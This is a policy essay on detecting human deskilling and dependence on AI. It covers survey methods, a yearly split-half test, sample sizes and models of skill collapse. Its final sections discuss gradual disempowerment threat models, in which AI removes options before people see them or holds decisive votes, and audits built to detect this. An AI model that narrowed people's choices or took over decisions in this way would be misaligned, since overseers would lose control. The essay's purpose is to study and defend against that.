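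Surveys could also measure willingness to act without AI, since someone may be able to do a task alone but refuse to try. METR found this when programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Questions could cover particular occasions, such as whether people put off a piece of work the last time a chatbot was unavailable. Answers about a recent event can still be wrong, but changing standards affect them less than answers to "Do you feel dependent?" One of Milton and colleagues' participants felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Another felt almost helpless without one, despite knowing "logically" that it was possible to learn new things without it.

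This loss of confidence could reduce people's influence even if their skills were intact. In the model of AI advice described at the start, people with a good fallback lose little by ignoring bad advice, but they have to know they have that fallback. A clerk who could spot an unlawful decision but no longer trusts her own reading of the rules may approve it as readily as a clerk who never learned them. Tests alone would not detect the first clerk's loss of confidence, because she would still pass them.

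Overconfidence also lets bad decisions through, because a clerk who wrongly believes she checks the AI's work carefully will approve them and tell a survey that everything is fine. Self-reported confidence is therefore most informative alongside a test score from the same person. Comparing the two can identify people who have lost confidence but not skill, and who may need practice and reassurance. It can also reveal a loss of skill that people haven't noticed and are therefore unlikely to seek help for.

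Other evidence suggests that young people haven't simply handed their judgement over to AI. Among employed members of Generation Z, 69% told Gallup that they would put more trust in work done without AI, and 28% in work done with its help. These answers measure trust in unaided work rather than the ability to do it, but young people who value such work have a reason to keep learning how to do it.

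### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) sets out a method survey researchers can use to correct for shifts in standards. People rate their own ability and that of several imaginary people described in the questionnaire. These descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, are the same for everyone. If two groups rate the same imaginary person differently, they are using different standards, and the researcher can adjust for it.

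In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in what their government did than people in Mexico, although Mexico had far more competitive elections. The order reversed once the researchers compared people's answers about themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, because the Chinese respondents had a lower standard for what counted as having a say.

The method could work for unaided skill. Suppose a survey asks how well people can check a written argument without AI, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well), and describes three people:

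- Ana can find a date or a name in a two-page letter, but can't tell whether its conclusion follows from the facts.
- Ben notices that a conclusion doesn't follow if somebody points him to the right paragraph.
- Carla reads an unfamiliar contract and finds two clauses that contradict each other.

The ratings below are invented.

| Rating given to | By a 50-year-old | By a 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
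| Ana | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 |
| Themselves | 4 | 4 |

Both rate themselves 4, so an ordinary survey would show no difference. But the 50-year-old claims to be as good as Carla, and the 20-year-old only as good as Ben. Researchers can compare whole cohorts by replacing each self-rating with its position among the vignettes: 1 for below Ana, 2 for level with Ana, 3 for between Ana and Ben, up to 7 for above Carla. The 50-year-old gets a 6 and the 20-year-old a 4.

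The correction depends on two assumptions. People have to apply the same standard to themselves as to Ana, Ben and Carla, and everyone has to understand the descriptions the same way. The first fails if people judge themselves more kindly than they judge strangers, at least if one generation does so more than another. The second could fail as technology changes, because a reader who has always had a chatbot might assume that Carla used one. Survey designers should therefore state plainly in the descriptions that she had no such help, and they must keep the wording the same in every survey.

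Hümmer and colleagues' data show why fixed examples are useful. They gave participants the same four problems in each wave, and the share who called the profit problem complex rose from 31.6% to 60.9%. The problem hadn't changed, so either the participants' standards or abilities had changed, or different people were answering. Turnover in the sample was so high that it may be enough to explain the rise. The same shift would be much harder to dismiss in a large survey that drew its samples the same way each time.

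Vignettes can't correct an honest mistake. METR's programmers understood "faster" in the usual way but were wrong about how fast they had worked, and reading about an imaginary programmer wouldn't have corrected that. The same is true of someone who hasn't read a contract unaided for five years and wrongly believes she could find the contradiction in Carla's. To find out how common such mistakes are, the surveyors could give a random tenth of respondents a real contract, with no AI available, and compare what those respondents find with what they said they could do.

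## Designing a set of indicators that could give warning

The American arithmetic test in which some nine-year-olds had calculators and others only pencil and paper came close to what a warning system for dependence on AI needs. Successive cohorts answered the same questions, and the calculators were randomly assigned. No current project does this for AI, although several cover part of it.

### What existing projects measure

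The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence*, motivated by concern about gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society. Like most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, these indicators describe AI rather than people's abilities.

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. On a five-member panel that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. If AI systems hold two of the seats, every such coalition still includes a human, but if they hold three, they can settle everything by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux advise governments and organisations to track the human share of these coalitions over time. They also want organisations to check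 whether they could restore human decision-making, which would take people with the necessary expertise. The report's three metrics don't measure whether such people exist.

Two other proposals concern skill itself. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) warns that children who hand their thinking to AI may never develop some abilities, and suggests tracking this as American paediatricians have tracked height and weight since 1977. A low score would be a reason to investigate, not a diagnosis. One candidate for this tracking is the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for each age. But if its publisher updates the norms using today's children, the scores will hide a decline shared by a whole cohort, because the average child will again score as average. Another candidate is a study of more than 10,000 adolescents, which would have to recruit children born later to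 compare generations. *Skill Rot and Skill Augmentation* (Liu, 2026), from the American testing organisation ETS, calls for measuring both the skills that weaken through disuse and those that AI extends, but proposes no test.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the most developed system. It combines records of students' conversations with ChatGPT and standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory, taken before, during and after they have access. Researchers are trying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. It comes closest to measuring each cohort's unaided skill, but the study lasts only several months, and students take the tests through ChatGPT. To show whether the 17-year-olds of 2035 can do less alone than those of 2026, the study would have to run for years, with supervised tests. An independent body should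 run the tests, because OpenAI sells the product under study.

The dashboard, the RAND metrics and the Brookings and ETS proposals don't yet measure unaided skill by cohort. PISA and the adult skills survey do, but their rounds are years apart and include no group working with AI.

### A yearly test in two halves

A better design would draw a new random sample of 18-year-olds every year and give everyone the same tasks under supervision, with a randomly chosen half allowed to use AI. The difference in performance between the two halves would be that year's dependence gap. Each person should work under only one condition, because Liu and colleagues found that people did worse without AI straight after using it.

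About a third of the tasks should stay the same from year to year, and the organisers should keep them secret. They should replace only a few of these tasks at a time, and run the old and new ones together for a year to link the scores. They should also check whether the old tasks have become dated, as the words in the American vocabulary quiz may have.

The AI can't stay the same in this way, since people will want to know what the latest systems add. A smaller third group could keep using a model saved from the first year, which is possible with models whose weights anyone can download. If this group's scores fell, a change in the AI couldn't be the reason. The organisers should also give the tasks to each AI alone, to see how much the people add.

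Samples of 30- and 45-year-olds should take the same test as the 18-year-olds each year. If only the 18-year-olds' unaided scores fell, the most likely explanation would be that they were failing to learn something. If scores fell in every age group, deskilling or a problem with the test would be more likely. These samples can't fully separate age, period and cohort effects, so the organisers should also retest some of the same people about every three years, much as Germany did with its adult skills survey.

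Researchers should log how often participants use AI on their devices, with their consent, because self-reports are unreliable. A smaller group could allow researchers to classify their conversations, since asking for an explanation and asking for a finished essay may affect learning differently. The logs need to cover every AI product a person uses, because otherwise someone who switched from ChatGPT to a rival would seem to have stopped using AI.

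Refusals to work without AI could bias the comparison. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the programmers in its later trial had withheld tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR lists fixed tasks as a possible remedy, and the organisers should also get people's agreement to take part before telling them which half they are in. Suppose 10% of the unaided half still drop out, and they would have scored half a standard deviation below those who stay. The average of those who stay would then be 0.05 standard deviations too high, which would hide half of a fall of 0.1. The refusal rate is therefore worth publishing every year, and a rise would itself be evidence of dependence.

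### Skills that bear on influence

The choice of tasks matters more than their number. The tasks should cover skills people need to question AI or manage without it.

| Skill | Possible task | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a wrong AI answer | Check 20 AI answers, six of which contain planted errors | Errors caught, and correct answers wrongly rejected |
| Judging evidence | Read two long articles that disagree and decide which claims have support | Accuracy, and whether the person finishes reading |
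| Running an essential service in an outage | Keep a simulated water plant or emergency call centre working without AI | Time to restore service, and dangerous mistakes |

The first task needs both scores because someone who rejected all 20 answers would catch every error without showing any judgement. The second uses long texts because PISA reading performance has declined most on those.

The third would make no sense for a random sample of 18-year-olds, since a country needs only a few people who can run a water plant, but each plant needs enough of them on every shift. A regulator could give every plant an unannounced drill each year and publish the share that passed. Testing every plant would remove sampling error, and recording when each operator trained would show whether the service relied on people close to retirement.

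### How many people to test

The sample has to be large enough to tell a real fall from chance. A reasonable aim is to detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations between two yearly waves. On PISA's scale, where the standard deviation is roughly 100 points, that is about 10 points, or half a year of learning by the OECD's rule of thumb. The number of people needed in each wave is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

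The 1.96 limits false alarms, whether apparent rises or falls, to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The 2 accounts for sampling error in both waves.

Testing pupils school by school is cheaper than drawing them from the whole country, but pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 21 pupils per school, if 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools, the variance of the estimate doubles and so does the number of pupils needed, to about 3,140. If 20% lies between schools, the variance is five times what it would be with pupils drawn from the whole country. Returning to the same schools each year would remove much of this extra error.

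These figures cover only the people tested without AI, so the full design needs more.

| Aim | People per wave, simple random sample | If clustering doubles the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 0.1 fall in unaided scores, no aided half | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| The same, with an equal aided half | 3,140 | 6,280 |
| Detect a 0.1 change in the dependence gap | 6,280 | up to 12,560 |

The gap needs the largest sample because a change in it involves four averages, each with its own error. Clustering should add less error to the gap if every school has pupils in both halves, because differences between schools then mostly cancel out. A yearly panel of 6,280 people would be expensive but realistic. For comparison, the adult skills survey tests about 5,000 people per country. The panel would be large enough to track unaided scores, which matter most, but it would need four times as many people to detect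 a fall of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

### Giving schools AI at different times

Even a large, well-run panel would show only that skills had fallen, not that AI was the reason. Governments could help establish the cause by giving schools or regions access to AI at different times, in random order.

Suppose one group of regions gets an AI tutor in 2027 and another waits until 2029. By 2028, average unaided scores have fallen from 60 to 57 in the first group and from 60 to 59 in the second. Whatever lowered scores in the second group, such as a new curriculum or more time on social media, probably affected the first group about equally. The tutor's estimated effect is therefore the remaining 2-point drop. This estimate assumes that scores in the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, which several years of earlier scores would help to check. Later comparisons should compare regions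 that have the tutor only with regions still waiting for it, because the effect may still be growing in the regions that started first.

Pupils in the waiting regions can also use a chatbot at home. If 70% of them already do, and the tutor raises the share using AI to 90% in the first group, the 2-point fall comes from a difference of 20 percentage points in use. Dividing 2 by 0.2 gives an average loss of 10 points among pupils who became users because of the tutor. This assumes the tutor had no effect on pupils who already used AI, which is doubtful if the tutor is better or worse for learning than what they used before.

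Estonia passed up most of this opportunity. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the country gave students at all 154 of its upper secondary schools access to a learning app based on ChatGPT from late January 2026. Between 64% and 90% of students were already using commercial tools. National coverage was fairer to students, but it left no similar schools without access for comparison. According to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the original plan was to add vocational schools a year after the rest. Those schools could serve as a comparison group, though a poor one if their students' scores were already following a different trend. The programme also includes a randomised trial, which should give better evidence.

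The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces three randomised trials in England for spring and summer 2027. In one, pupils will revise science with guided AI, with standard AI or without AI, then take an unaided test one to two weeks later. Another will examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. If the researchers kept the questions secret and repeated the unaided tests with new pupils every year, the results would begin a cohort series.

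### Models in which lost skill is hard to recover

How early the indicators must give warning depends on whether people can regain a lost skill. In several recent models, using AI can trap people because they lose skill and then find it even less worthwhile to work without AI.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people as copying whichever way of working seems to bring others better results. In the model, experts take up AI only if its work is worth more than theirs. Once everyone depends on AI, people who try to work without it start with almost no skill, so few others want to copy them. With one set of assumed rates, people return to independent work only if the value of AI's work drops below about a third of an expert's. This threshold depends on how fast people relearn but not on how fast they forget.

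A temporary increase in the value of AI's work can be enough to create lasting dependence. In simulations, Lambiotte raised that value from 60% to 120% of the value of an expert's work, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 60%. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

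Lambiotte also found that two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can end up in opposite states, depending on whether users or non-users hold the skill. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) found that when people rarely change their habits, society is less likely to get stuck but can split into a highly skilled group and a dependent one. A yearly panel should therefore publish the whole spread of scores, separately for heavy users, light users and people who have recently changed how much they use AI. Neither model uses real data to set its rates, so they are better guides to what to measure than to what will happen.

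The trap can also involve shared knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who add to common knowledge as a by-product of learning for themselves. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) explains that accurate personal advice from AI makes that learning less worthwhile. If common knowledge falls below a critical level, learning and knowledge can decline together. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and that including them would change its results. This is a good reason to keep testing older people, who may be able to teach what the young haven't learned.

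### A sharp threshold, and why it is not a forecast

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and give a number. They measure human skill, the share of tasks people delegate and AI's capability on scales from 0 to 1, and use two equations:

change in skill = learning rate × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × (1 − delegation) − forgetting rate × skill × delegation

change in delegation = delegation × (1 − delegation) × [sensitivity × (AI capability − skill) + peer pressure × average delegation]

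In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they know very little. They forget in proportion to what they delegate. In the second equation, they delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. Average skill drops to 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold at an AI capability of about 0.85.

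Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do 20% of tasks without AI, the equivalent of one day a week. With AI capability at 0.90, the rule raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they report as preserving 92% more capability. But people start at 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their skill and end up well below 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Only the strictest rule they tried, 40%, keeps final skill above 0.5.

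The forgetting rates come from four studies:

- Park and colleagues treat the Turkish pupils' 17% shortfall in the exam as forgetting, but it was missed learning.
- The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21%, for reasons that remain in dispute.
- Park and colleagues convert the correlation of −0.68 among 13 Montreal drivers into a 30% loss of skill, but a correlation doesn't give the size of a loss.
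- In a study of airline pilots, 38% failed basic tasks. The paper counts this as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years.

Park and colleagues chose different rates for the simulations behind the threshold, 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting. The simulations' unit of time has no fixed length in weeks or years. The threshold is also just above the skill people start with, probably because people in the model delegate more once AI is better than they are.

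In their main empirical test, Park and colleagues fit the first equation to PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but much of it probably reflects lasting differences between countries. Internet use stands in for delegation, and nearly all the data predate chatbots. The test also doesn't use the second equation, in which people decide how much to delegate, so it can't confirm a threshold that depends on those decisions.

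In Park and colleagues' comparison of AI and expert scores, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023, and a later AI model had reached 0.96 by April 2025. If the threshold were a forecast, a collapse should already be under way. But nobody can check this against test scores, because their model of collapse has no timescale in years. They call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

The claim that recovery would take centuries is weaker still. According to the supplement, climbing from no skill to 0.5 without AI takes about 2,000 units of time, but solving the paper's equation with the same rates gives about 92. Skill takes about 69 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 when people delegate everything to AI. In this model, relearning is therefore not much slower than forgetting, and the harder problem is getting people to stop delegating.

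*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) also models when institutions would lose the capacity to challenge AI's recommendations beyond recovery. This happens after 15 to 20 years in the main version, and after anything from 8 to 50 years under other assumed rates. Sahoo treats the fact that every version reaches this point of no return as support for the model, but the equation for capacity contains only losses, so that result is to be expected.

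A government cannot use any of these models to determine the score at which it should act. The models are still a reason to measure how fast people relearn. The panel could do this by offering some low scorers a month of unaided practice and then testing them again.

### False alarms, missed alarms and gaming

With a single skill, chance alone would produce an apparent fall in about 2.5% of years. With ten skills, the chance of at least one false alarm each year would be about 22% if the errors were independent. Requiring the next year's sample to confirm the fall would cut this to about 4%, but it would also delay action by a year and raise the share of real 0.1 falls that go undetected from 20% to about 30%. A single fall could be enough to justify a small measure, such as an extra hour of unaided practice a week, because a false alarm would do little harm, but a ban on AI in schools should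 need much stronger evidence.

Even with a larger sample, the panel could miss a decline. It might test the wrong skills, or the average might hold steady while the weakest people got much worse. It also couldn't detect a loss that started before the first wave, as is the case with satellite navigation. That is a good reason to begin soon, even with an imperfect test.

People may also try to raise the scores without improving the skills they are meant to measure. If a ministry ranked schools by their unaided scores, teachers would drill pupils on tasks like those in the test, and scores could rise while wider skills declined. Publishing only national and regional results would weaken the incentive to drill. The organisers should also publish how many people each region excluded, because leaving out weak pupils is an easy way to raise an average. AI companies would have a reason to influence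 the results if a wide dependence gap would bring regulation, so they should not see the tasks in advance.

### Who should act, and when

A warning indicator is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Governments should agree on the thresholds and who must respond before the first results arrive, while nobody knows who will look bad. The levels below are a starting point and are based on judgement, not on any of the models.

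| Finding | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided scores of 18-year-olds fall by 0.1 standard deviations, and the next wave confirms it | The office that runs the panel | Check the sample, the tasks and the older groups, then publish |
| They fall by 0.2, or by 0.1 with evidence from staggered access that AI contributed | The education ministry | Protect time for unaided practice and add unaided exams |
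| An essential service fails its outage drill | The industry's regulator | Require retraining and another drill within three months |
| Officials catch fewer planted errors at work, but their test scores hold steady | The national audit office | Review their workload, deadlines and power to object |

A wider dependence gap alone should not trigger any of these, but it should prompt service operators to plan for a more disruptive outage.

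### Losing influence with skills intact

The most serious objection to the whole design is that people could lose influence without losing any skill. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI can reduce human control by replacing people in decisions, gaining a vote of its own, or deciding which options people see, and none of these requires anyone to become less able. A committee that was excellent at judging evidence would have little control if an AI system had already removed every option it rated poorly.

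The indicators need to cover decisions as well as skills. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

A falling override rate doesn't necessarily mean that officials are deferring more to AI. Suppose they reject 10% of a system's recommendations in 2026 and 2% in 2030. If the system's error rate has also dropped from 10% to 2%, they may be rejecting every bad recommendation and no good ones in both years. An auditor could check by slipping in a few recommendations that officials ought to reject, as Krueger suggests. The auditor could also remove a good option from some of the lists that officials receive and count how often anyone asks for it.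 This would test whether the system controls which options officials consider, which override rates don't measure.

Officials who miss planted errors both at work and in the unaided test need training. If they catch the errors in the test but let them through at work, more training won't help. They may have only two minutes per case, or a manager who penalises delay, so the job needs to change.
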